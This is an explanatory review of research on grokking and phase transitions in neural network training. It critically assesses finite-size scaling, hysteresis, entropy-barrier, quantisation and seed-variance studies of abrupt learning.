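Physicists tell a phase transition from a crossover by comparing systems of several sizes, a method called *finite-size scaling*. If the change is a transition, they look for barriers and hysteresis to decide whether it is first-order.

### Three tests that can each fail

The easiest test is whether the change gets steeper as the system grows. It does for the locked magnets but not for the independent ones. Steepening is weak evidence of a true transition, though, because a crossover can also get steeper up to a certain system size.

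A stricter test uses the *Binder cumulant*, which physicists compute from many repeated measurements of the order parameter m:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages. In a cold magnet, m is always close to +M or −M, so ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. In a hot magnet, m follows a bell curve around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ is 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. As the magnet warms, U falls from 2/3 to 0, and it falls faster in larger magnets.

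Near a continuous transition at temperature T_c, changing the size N only multiplies m by an overall factor, which cancels in U, and rescales the temperature axis, so that m depends on (T − T_c) · N^(1/ν) for some constant ν. At T_c this product is zero for every N, so the curves of U for all sizes cross there, apart from small corrections. In a crossover, the curves have no common crossing point.

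The last test measures how fluctuations in m change with system size. Near a continuous transition, the variance of m across repeated measurements peaks at the critical point. In suitable units, the height of this peak grows as a power of the system's size, whereas in a crossover it levels off as the system grows.

### The tests applied to modular addition

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi and colleagues ran these tests on a two-layer transformer that learns addition modulo a prime p. They used p as the system size and the fraction f of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. They chose p over the network's width because raising p gives a larger task from the same family without changing the architecture or optimiser.

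Their order parameter measures how far the network's internal patterns concentrate in a few directions. They recorded the 128 numbers that represent each of up to 7,600 held-out sums just before the output layer, then ranked the directions in this space by variance. The order parameter is

m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others)

It is 0 if the two shares are equal, 2.2 if the top five hold 90% of the variance, and 4.6 if they hold 99%. Unlike restricted loss, it doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. Five is a practical choice. Using three led to the same conclusion, but using ten separated the two groups of directions less clearly.

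Each network trained for up to 40,000 steps with a weight decay of 1, and m was averaged over the last 1,000 steps. The first sweep covered 6,500 networks, with 50 random starts for each combination of 13 primes and 10 fractions. A second sweep covered the critical region in more detail.

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
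| Crossing point of the U curves | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The change in m became steeper as p grew, so the networks passed the first test. The U curves crossed close together, with no significant drift as p increased. For the last test, Bi and colleagues fitted two curves to the peak variance between random starts, a power of p and a curve of the form 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits by AIC, a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters. Both curves had two parameters, so the difference in AIC reflects only the fit. If each prime contributed one data point, the levelling-off curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the first sweep and about 16 times in the second.

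They conclude that the change resembles a transition and that a smooth crossover describes it poorly. Subtraction and multiplication gave the same result in the first sweep, though their crossings occurred at different fractions. This is the most direct evidence that some change in these networks sharpens with size, and it doesn't depend on test accuracy.

The small spreads understate the uncertainty in the crossing point, because Bi and colleagues excluded crossings outside the main cluster. An earlier summary of the first sweep put the crossing for addition at 0.411 instead of 0.390. The second sweep used larger primes and gave a higher value, which could be due to either its finer grid or a slow drift with p.

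### First-order or continuous

At a first-order transition, some networks should be in one state and some in the other. If a share q of them has m = 1 and the rest have m = 0, then

U = 1 − 1/(3q)

This is 1/3 when the groups are equal in size and negative when fewer than a third of the networks are in the high state. At q = 1/5 it is −0.67, which happens to match the value Bi and colleagues extrapolated from the second sweep.

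But the 50 values of m behind each of the most suspicious points, for p = 307 and p = 397, formed a single peak, so the order of the transition remained unresolved. In the first sweep, the lowest U had extrapolated to about zero, which is weak evidence for a continuous transition.

Their check for two groups may not be sensitive enough. One part requires a clear gap with similar numbers of networks on each side, but U becomes strongly negative only when the groups are unbalanced. With ten networks in one state and forty in the other, a smoothed histogram could also blur two peaks into one. However, a few networks with unusually high m can make U negative even without a second state. Several hundred random starts at one critical point would probably show whether a second state exists.

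### What these tests leave open

The main limitation is the alternative that Bi and colleagues tested against. The curve 1 − e^(−bp) bends downwards from the start, so it can never grow faster than p itself. Any faster growth counts against it, even if the growth stops later. For example, the curve

p² / (p² + 1,000²)

levels off at 1, so it describes a crossover. Between p = 53 and p = 397 it grows 49-fold, while p² grows 56-fold. A test with primes only up to 397 would have trouble distinguishing the two. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they rejected one simple alternative and not every possible crossover. They also found their range of sizes too small for reliable critical exponents, with estimates of 1/ν between 0.5 and 3.0.

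The logarithm in the order parameter m causes another problem. The curves of U for different sizes meet because a size-dependent factor that multiplies m cancels. If the factor multiplies the ratio of variances instead, the logarithm turns it into an added constant, which doesn't cancel and can change U considerably. For example, if half the networks have m = 1 and half have m = 3, U is 0.45, but subtracting 1 from every value lowers it to 0.33. A magnet has a natural zero, where up and down balance, but the zero of m depends on the choice of five directions. The variance of m could also grow simply because the high value of m rises with p. Dividing the variance by the squared height of the change would test for this.

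It is also unclear what happens as p goes to infinity. The network represents each sum with 128 numbers whatever the value of p, and for the largest prime tested it must distinguish 397 answers. Bi and colleagues expect the network's capacity to begin to matter for much larger p. A limit in which the width grows with p might give a different result.

These tests concern a transition that occurs as the fraction of training data varies. They compare networks at the end of training, so they don't show whether test accuracy rises more steeply over time as p grows. The final states also depend on how long the networks are trained. At f = 0.4, a run of 40,000 steps uses each training sum about 18,000 times if p = 53, but only about 325 times if p = 397.

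Other data show that run length can strongly affect an apparent threshold. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 networks on addition modulo 113 at each of three data fractions, for up to 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). None grokked with 25% of the addition table, 11 grokked with 30%, and all 16 grokked with 40%. The 11 networks that grokked at 30% reached 50% test accuracy between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. If training had stopped at epoch 25,000, none of them would have grokked, and the threshold would have appeared to lie above 30%. Each fraction used only one random split of the table, so the counts are a rough guide.

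Bi and colleagues think a transition explains a common crossing point better than general slowness does. They could check this by doubling the length of the runs and seeing whether the crossing moves.

### Cascades in the gradient

A different kind of size comparison comes from two 2026 papers by a single author. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, treats the gradient as though it could set off avalanches. A program assigns each of the network's N weights to a point in a randomly generated graph and gives it that weight's gradient. Points in the top 10% by size are active, and each passes 30% of its value to its neighbours, which may become active in turn. The avalanche's size is the number of activations over at most 20 rounds. Wang compares networks of different sizes and fits

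largest avalanche ∝ N^D

An exponent D of 1 means that avalanches grow in proportion to the network.

The first paper trained networks on XOR, a task in which the network must report whether two binary inputs differ. Across eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 weights, D rose from about 0.90 before the network learned the task to about 1.20 afterwards. XOR has only four inputs and Wang trained on all of them, so there was no test set and no grokking in the usual sense.

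Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, then studied transformers that did grok addition modulo 59. Across six sizes, from 6,635 to 115,003 weights, D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it. From the smallest network to the largest, the largest avalanche grew about 24-fold before grokking and about 14-fold after it. D stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked. Wang proposes that grokking happens when D crosses 1, from either side, and that D = 1 acts as an attractor.

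These results don't test for a phase transition the way Bi and colleagues do. D comes from a single fit across all network sizes, so it can't show whether the change becomes sharper in larger networks. Wang also describes D as changing continuously during training. If D = 1 were an attractor, D should stay close to 1, but it passes through 1 and moves away.

The threshold always makes a tenth of the weights active, so the first round alone produces N/10 activations, which explains a value of D near 1. Consistent with this, random gradients gave a D of about 1 in Wang's controls. The departure from 1 is the informative part, but it is small. Wang attributes a change in D of only 0.20 to grokking, while on modular addition D differed by up to 0.14 between runs that trained on the redistributed gradients and runs in which the program only monitored training.

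The crossing also depends on how Wang aligns the runs. Networks of different sizes grokked at very different times, so Wang measured time relative to each network's jump. Without this alignment, D didn't visibly cross 1 in the networks that grokked. Wang presents D as an early warning because networks that later grokked differed from the others 100 to 200 epochs before the jump. But D can't be calculated for a single network, and the comparison required first sorting the networks by whether they grokked.

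### Transitions derived from theory

In simple models, researchers can derive a transition instead of inferring it from a few system sizes. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two models in which a student learns a rule from a teacher. It derives exact critical exponents, the probability that a student groks, and the distribution of grokking times. In these models, grokking occurs because the rule is local, meaning each output depends only on nearby inputs. The paper also compares the theory with simulations of cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to their neighbours.

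The term "phase transition" is therefore exact in at least one setting, and the theory also covers when grokking occurs. The theory doesn't establish that the same exponents apply to a transformer that does modular addition, because that task has no obvious counterpart to nearby cells.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, allowed both layers to learn. They assumed that training includes weight decay and constant random noise, and that it continues until the statistics of the weights stop changing. In their first model, the correct answer depends on a single combination z of d random inputs:

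y = z + ε(z³ − 3z)

The order parameter Φ measures how well one hidden unit lines up with that combination. Its probability is proportional to e^(−d·S(Φ)), where S is a smooth function that doesn't grow with d. At first, S has its only minimum at Φ = 0, where the unit ignores the rule. New minima near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally deep when the quantity

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

reaches about 30.2 (for ε = −0.3). Here n is the number of training examples, σ² the strength of the noise, N the network's width, and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights.

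Because the exponent contains the factor d, a small difference between minima has a larger effect on their relative probability as d grows. If one minimum lies 0.01 above another, its state is about 4.5 times less probable when d = 150, but about 10⁶⁵ times less probable when d = 15,000. In the limit of infinite d, a hidden unit can occupy only the deepest minima.

To check the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several scales, starting from 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and 3,000 examples. With their settings, u reaches 30.2 at a noise strength of about 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part of the rule near that level. The onset became sharper as they scaled up the model.

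### A first-order transition without a jump in the error

In this theory the network's average error doesn't jump, though a first-order transition usually involves a jump. Once some hidden units line up with the rule, the remaining error is smaller and pulls less on the other units, so only some of them switch. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing vapour in a closed container, where droplets form and the pressure stops rising before all the vapour has condensed. As the noise falls further, more units switch while the two kinds of minimum stay equally deep.

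The second model, which learns modular addition, shows the same pattern. For p = 401, the mixture of switched and unswitched units begins at a noise strength of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Between these values, the error falls by 30%. The error curve has a corner at each end of this range but no gap, so the network's error changes continuously even though the individual units are in two clearly different states.

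This transition occurs as the amount of data, noise or width changes. Like the switch in the Bayesian posterior, it doesn't involve training time. Rubin and colleagues also replaced sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this "washes out" the gap between training and test performance, though they saw such a gap in simulations with finite datasets. For modular addition, they made the calculation possible by adding an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights, and they report similar results for a more natural version of it.

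The theory therefore supports a real transition in how hidden units represent the rule, but it doesn't explain a jump at a particular training step.

### Counting solutions instead of following one

If a barrier separates memorising from generalising, it can be a rise in the loss or an *entropy barrier*, a bottleneck through which few settings of the weights lead. Suppose two large regions of equally low training loss are connected only by a tiny region. A network that moves at random will take a long time to cross from one to the other, even if its loss never has to rise.

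In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a bottleneck in transformers that learn arithmetic. They estimated the entropy of each combination of training loss and test accuracy, a logarithmic measure of how many weight settings produce that combination. They found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising, and present this as a challenge to the first-order account. They also found that generalising solutions have much higher entropy than memorising ones.

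They propose that grokking resembles the relaxation of glass. The network fits the training data so quickly that it gets stuck in an atypical arrangement, as a liquid does when it cools too fast to crystallise. It then drifts slowly towards the more numerous solutions, which generalise. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) interprets grokking the same way and describes the end point as the state of maximum entropy.

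In physics, such slowness can occur without a phase transition. *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* describes a model in which N particles occupy N boxes and the energy falls as more boxes become empty. As the number of occupied boxes shrinks, each holds more particles and takes longer to empty by chance. At low temperature, the energy depends strongly on the cooling rate and relaxes extremely slowly, yet the model shows no sign of a thermodynamic phase transition. A long plateau in test accuracy is therefore not evidence of a phase transition.

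The glass account explains late generalisation by slow relaxation, but it explains the abruptness less well. Relaxation is often gradual, so something must make the last part fast. In modular arithmetic, this could be the zero-margin cut-off combined with self-reinforcing growth, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

It is also harder to show that a barrier is absent than that one is present. Zhang and colleagues describe each network by two numbers, and networks on opposite sides of a barrier could have the same two numbers. Similarly, a mountain may separate two lakes at the same altitude, but a table of how much land lies at each altitude wouldn't show this. A barrier might appear if the researchers counted solutions by an internal quantity, such as the alignment Φ of the hidden units.

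### Hysteresis under a changing weight penalty

Direct evidence of barriers comes from experiments that vary β, the strength of a penalty on the squared weights, which acts much like weight decay. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then raised β in small steps and retrained it each time. The error jumped at five values of β, and at each jump the network stopped recognising particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights followed almost the same curve.

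They attribute the jumps to the shape of the error surface. Where the surface bends downwards between two regions, the penalty can create two valleys with a ridge between them. Raising β then removes one valley, much as tilting the curve did for the rolling ball. Near one of the jumps, they found a direction in which the error's curvature became negative.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, worked this out for linear networks. If the data contain a mode of strength s and a three-layer network has learned it with strength v, the penalised loss is

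V(v) = (v − s)²/2 + (3β/2) · v^(2/3)

The penalty rises steeply near v = 0, so the loss always has a valley at zero, where the network has not learned the mode. A second valley exists only if β is below 3(s/4)^(4/3), or about 0.35 for s = 0.8. When β reaches that value, the second valley disappears and v drops from s/4 to zero. With two layers, the penalty is βv and the learned strength is s − β, which shrinks to zero without a jump as β increases. The type of transition therefore depends on the network's depth.

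Below the threshold, a network's state can depend on its history. Ersoy and Wiesner trained networks with about 170 weights on data with two modes, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. A network that started from ordinary random weights learned both modes in about 10 epochs. A network that a stronger penalty had already reduced to one mode took about 5,500 epochs to recover the second. Recovery from weights reduced to no modes took more than 10,000 epochs. Only the starting weights differed, since the penalty, data and learning rate were the same.

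They attribute the escape to the noise from training on random batches, which they treat as a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. By the Arrhenius law, the logarithm of the waiting time should then rise in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate. Results from five learning rates, with 50 random starts each, fit a straight line with an R² of 0.991.

That fit is less decisive than it looks, because a lower learning rate slows all of training. If there were no barrier and the waiting time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, the same five points would still give an R² of about 0.91. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a better test, because it changes the noise without changing the average speed.

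Ersoy and Wiesner also give the penalty in the main runs inconsistently, as 0.32 in one place and 0.03 in another. The two valleys are equally deep when the penalty β is (s/2)^(4/3), or 0.295 for the weaker mode. At 0.32, the formula therefore implies that a network leaving the state with one mode would end at a higher penalised loss. The dependence on starting weights is a direct experimental result, but the reported barrier heights need checking.

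### From a prepared trap to grokking

Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put networks into the trap, while their randomly initialised networks avoided it. The experiment therefore shows that a barrier can cause a long delay, but not that ordinary training leads networks into the trap. In most runs, training and test error also fell together.

A further experiment with only 25 training examples produced a gap between the two. In a network that started with one mode, test error fell sharply towards training error after about 1,500 epochs. Because the network was linear and the data noisy, it never fitted the training set perfectly. The batch size was again 64, larger than the training set. Unless the program drew examples repeatedly, every step used all 25 and there was no batch noise to push the network over a barrier, so something else may have caused the escape.

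Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without batch noise, so batch noise can't be necessary for grokking in general. Where it does push networks out of a fixed trap, they should escape at a constant rate. Some should therefore escape early, as they would in the random search that Barak and colleagues ruled out.

The 30% runs of Opus and Lu don't look like this. None of the 16 networks reached 50% test accuracy in the first 28,860 epochs, and then 11 did so within the next 9,000. If escapes occurred at a constant rate matching the overall count, the chance of seeing none for that long would be roughly 1 in 7,000. The networks must have been changing during the plateau, which fits a slow drift better than a fixed trap, though a drift that lowers a barrier would also fit. The runs with 40% of the table varied much more, ending anywhere between epochs 4,372 and 26,838, so chance escapes are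 more plausible there.

### Comparing independently trained networks

Opus and Lu designed their study to answer another question about glass-like behaviour, namely whether the pattern of overlaps between networks changes when they grok. Physicists study glassy systems by comparing *replicas*, independent copies of the same system. If all the copies settle into one kind of state, every pair overlaps by about the same amount. If there are many different states, the overlaps spread out or form several groups.

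Under the rules that Opus and Lu had registered in advance, the study's outcome was "UNDETERMINED". Two networks can be identical except for the order of their hidden units, so a program has to match the units before it compares the weights. The program they used reordered the connections between units but not the units' bias terms, which changed what the networks compute. They also required results at two levels of numerical precision to agree to within one part in a million, although normal rounding error in a sum of 227,313 terms is roughly 57 times larger.

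They did find that the overlaps varied about 5.6 times as much after grokking as before. But the faulty matching could have created or distorted this difference, and they didn't run the planned comparison that would have separated the effects of grokking from those of further training. Their test for several groups of overlaps had no power to detect the differences they simulated, so its negative result isn't evidence that such groups are absent. The study is worth repeating with correct matching, because none of the other studies compares independent networks weight by weight.

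### Whether the results conflict

The clearest disagreement is between Rubin and colleagues, who derive a first-order transition, and Zhang and colleagues, who find no entropy barrier. The two results may still be compatible, because they concern different systems. Rubin and colleagues studied two-layer networks in an infinite limit, with constant noise and enough time to reach equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues sampled finite transformers and described them by different quantities. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, the barrier between two states grows with the number of inputs, so a small network might have a barrier too low to notice. Sampling the alignment Φ in one set of networks, at several sizes, would allow a direct comparison of the two approaches.

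The other results differ mainly in what the experimenters varied. Bi and colleagues changed the amount of training data, and Ersoy and Wiesner changed the weight penalty. Changing either one could produce a true transition even if an ordinary training run does not cross one. A transition and slow relaxation can also occur together, as some theories of glass-forming liquids suggest.

A hysteresis experiment on modular addition could separate several of these accounts. A researcher would train one network on half the addition table until it grokked, then continue training it on a smaller share, such as 30%. A second network would train on the same 30% from random weights. The researcher would then test both networks on sums that neither had seen in training. If their accuracies converged with longer training, slow relaxation would explain the difference. If a barrier kept them apart, the time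 to converge should grow very quickly with the modulus p and the network's width.

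## When a smooth curve hides abrupt change

A smooth curve doesn't rule out sudden changes, because averaging can turn a series of them into a gradual slope. Test loss is an average over examples, and many published curves are also averaged over training runs.

### A thousand switches

Suppose a network learns 1,000 equally important skills over 10,000 steps. It learns each skill all at once, the first at step 10, the second at step 20, and so on. Its average score then rises by 0.1 percentage points every ten steps, which looks like a straight line on a plot.

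The switches don't have to be evenly spaced. If each skill switches on at a random step, the average typically stays within two percentage points of the same line. The slope of the average at each step is the share of skills that switch on at that step, so it shows when skills appear but not how quickly each one does.

A second network, whose 1,000 skills all improve together by 0.01 percentage points per step, has practically the same average. Halfway through training, however, the first network has 500 skills at 100% and 500 at zero, while the second has every skill at 50%. A researcher has to look at the spread of individual scores to tell the two networks apart.

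### The quantisation model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain how language models' loss can fall smoothly with size while some abilities appear suddenly. They propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they call *quanta*, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the loss also follows a power law as networks grow.

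To see why, suppose the network needs quantum number k with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and pays a fixed penalty whenever it needs a quantum it hasn't learned. After it has learned the first n quanta, the remaining loss is proportional to

1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(αn^α)

The nth quantum removes about α/n of the avoidable loss that remains. With α = 1, the first quantum removes 61% of the avoidable loss, but the hundredth removes only about 1% of the remainder and the thousandth about 0.1%. These later drops are too small to see in the overall curve, even though the loss on examples that need a given quantum falls all at once.

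On this account, grokking in modular addition is easy to see because one rule covers the whole addition table. A language model learns many unrelated things at different times, so similar jumps would not be visible in its average loss.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets built to test it. They then used language models' gradients to sort the models' behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the power law the theory requires.

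The power law in the loss is weak evidence for quanta, because other assumptions also produce one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) assumes that a network has to cross barriers to reach better algorithms, and that the heights of these barriers follow an exponential distribution. If the time to cross a barrier of height B is proportional to e^B and the average height is b, the share of barriers that take longer than t to cross is proportional to t^(−1/b). This is also a power law, and deriving it requires no assumption about how often the network uses each skill.

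### Splitting the loss by example and direction

A more direct way to find hidden steps is to plot the loss on each example separately. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chang and colleagues (2024), who did this for a million tokens of held-out text in five training runs. The loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, at points that recurred from run to run, which wouldn't happen if the changes were random noise.

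But one token can depend on several skills. To predict the hundreds digit of a sum, for example, a network has to add two digits and carry from the tens. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits each token's loss further, by direction in weight space.

At regular intervals in training, they found the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions they had already chosen. They then estimated how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token. If the weights move by Δw between two checkpoints (saved copies of the network), the contribution of direction b is approximately

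(b · ∇L) × (b · Δw)

plus a correction for curvature. For example, suppose the gradient on a token is −2 along one direction and 1 along another. If the weights move 0.1 along the first and 0.05 along the second, the contributions are −0.2 and 0.05, and the loss falls by about 0.15.

Adding up these contributions over time gives a separate curve for each token and direction. For each direction, a clustering program groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes and discards those that fit no group. Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that tokens in the same group rely on the same skill.

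They date a breakthrough in a curve f to the time t at which this quantity is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

It measures how much the slope changes between the Δ steps before t and the Δ steps after it. A cluster has a *hidden breakthrough* if the average date for its tokens falls after the ordinary loss has levelled off. In the arithmetic experiment, Δ was 100 steps and the loss levelled off at about step 1,000.

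This definition doesn't show that anything abrupt happened, because every curve has a point where the quantity is largest. Curves that wobbled at random for 10,000 steps would have an average date near step 5,000, and each would count as a hidden breakthrough. The printed formula also finds where an accuracy curve starts to rise but where a loss curve stops falling, so the dates mark the ends of drops unless the program reverses the sign of the loss.

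Even a real bend shows only that the curve changes quickly at the resolution of the window. A researcher could test for something sharper by halving Δ and checking how the largest value changes. Once Δ is small, that value falls to a quarter if the curve is smooth, falls to a half if it has a corner, and stays the same if it has a jump.

### Carrying digits and English grammar

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a transformer with about 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 answer digits through training and checked whether the clusters separated digits that need a carry from those that don't. They also tried other ways of splitting the loss:

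| How they split the loss | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No split by direction | 51% | 0% |
| By individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| By random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| By high-curvature directions, with checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30.4% |
| By high-curvature directions, in order | 97% | 35.5% |

Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. Its 51% result for carries is close to chance, since a carry reaches the tens digit in 45% of random sums and the hundreds digit in 49.5%.

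The method clearly finds the carrying skill. Each cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, and a group that large would almost never be 97% carries by chance, even when it is the best of the many clusters that 50 directions produce. Random directions did nearly as well on this measure, so most of the benefit seems to come from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used.

The evidence that the network learns such skills abruptly is weaker, because it depends heavily on the choice of directions. Random directions gave hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1% of clusters, so the clustering alone is unlikely to produce the 35.5%. High curvature could still contribute, though. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that weights tend to oscillate along sharply curved directions. Oscillation can produce late bends. They removed directions along which the average loss rose over training, but a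 direction can oscillate and still lower the loss overall. About 45 of the 50 directions also came from checkpoints after step 1,000, which could favour late changes. Shuffling the checkpoints doesn't test this, because it changes only their order.

A drop in a token's loss along one direction also needn't lower its total loss, because the loss may rise along another direction at the same time. If the two cancel, the network's answer may hardly change. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average nearly half of all tokens. The remaining curves therefore show the improvements without the rises that may have offset them.

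They next trained a transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, they kept the 26 along which the average loss fell. In 22 of those, they could describe at least one cluster by one or two parts of speech. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some clusters had sudden changes along a direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

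The English results are harder to judge because all the comparisons in the table come from arithmetic. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering on arithmetic and refined the English labels by hand. A useful check would be to find the clusters in one training run and see whether the same tokens change at the same time in another.

### Two changes inside one drop in the loss

A drop in the average loss sometimes contains more than one change. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, from three random starts and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

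They tracked an internal pattern and an ability during this drop. The pattern was attention heads linking a word to its grammatical partners, such as a verb to its object. They measured it by comparing these links with grammatical diagrams of newspaper sentences. The ability was scoring a grammatical sentence higher than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

The internal pattern appeared first, in a sudden spike at the start of the drop in loss. It then levelled off, and the grammatical ability began to improve sharply while the loss was still falling.

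To test whether the pattern matters, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attending to a word's grammatical partners. Networks trained with this penalty never clearly developed either the pattern or the more complex grammatical abilities. This is good evidence that the network needs such attention to learn grammar. But the penalty may also stop the network from attending to the same words for other purposes, so it doesn't completely isolate the role of the specialised heads. Chen and colleagues also note that among networks trained from different random starts, those with more of the pattern weren't reliably better at grammar.

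Suppressing the pattern also revealed a competing strategy. The penalised networks' loss dropped earlier, at about step 6,000, and for a while they did better than ordinary ones. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the network later outperformed the ordinary one, though the advantage was no longer significant after more training. The smooth early part of an ordinary run may therefore hide competition between two strategies.

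As controls, Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous metrics and plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. The abrupt changes remained, so a cut-off in accuracy like the one Schaeffer and colleagues criticised can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues dated the changes with the same slope formula as Kangaslahti and colleagues, using a window of 5,000 steps in one example. The drop took about 10,000 of the 300,000 steps they analysed, so it was fast but not necessarily discontinuous.

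### Vocabulary in a model of Shakespeare

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah and Tao Hong looked for hidden changes in the text that a network writes. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random starts. They generated text repeatedly over 600 epochs and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

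The loss fell smoothly, but the generated text changed quickly around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed.

Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and then fell below it, while the ratio for incorrect words rose from below 1 to about 1. Hong and Hong interpret these opposite changes as a reorganisation of the model's language.

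A simpler explanation is that the share of correct words increased. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.8, even if no new pattern forms. This explanation doesn't account for the brief return towards 1 that Hong and Hong saw in the ratio for correct words.

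The sudden rise in correct words could come from a cut-off in the metric, which counts a word as correct only if every letter is right. Hong and Hong also mostly had the program choose the top-ranked character, so a small change in the scores can change the text. They present their statistics as continuous measures that avoid this problem, but the statistics describe text that depends on those choices.

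The change appeared in all five runs, so it's unlikely to be an accident of one random start. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they used only one architecture and one dataset, and leave comparing several sizes to future work. Repeating the measurements with the probabilities of whole words, instead of generated text, would show how much of the change comes from the cut-off.

### Averages that describe few actual runs

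Averaging over training runs can hide abrupt change even in a single ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They taught the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

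At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks handling the longer numbers well and others failing. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average rises from 36% to 54%, though no run scores near either average. The most common score jumps from zero to 90%.

Across runs with different seeds, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain network size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also mostly changed gradually. A researcher who trains one network at each size might therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

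To check whether the clusters came from all-or-nothing scoring, Zhao and colleagues recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged this over the test examples. The results still formed two clusters. Loss can't magnify differences between token scores the way accuracy can, so the two groups of networks must have given tokens substantially different scores.

They found similar clusters in larger models. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, reset its final attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, the main difference between the groups was whether a model had learned to answer in the right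 format.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They confirmed this (p < 0.001) with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. For comparison, they plotted the ordinary language-modelling loss for 80 seeds and found a single, nearly symmetric peak, so random variation between runs doesn't always produce two clusters.

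These results show that training can lead to distinct outcomes, but they don't show that any network changed abruptly, since a network could approach either outcome gradually. The Qwen experiments also start with most of each model's weights unchanged, so their results may not apply to training from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues found one sudden change in the distribution itself. The cluster of successful runs appeared when the addition network reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. They interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. But layers come only in whole numbers, so nobody can check whether the change would be smooth at intermediate depths.

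Other evidence suggests that seeds often matter less. Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across seeds, though some runs were exceptions.

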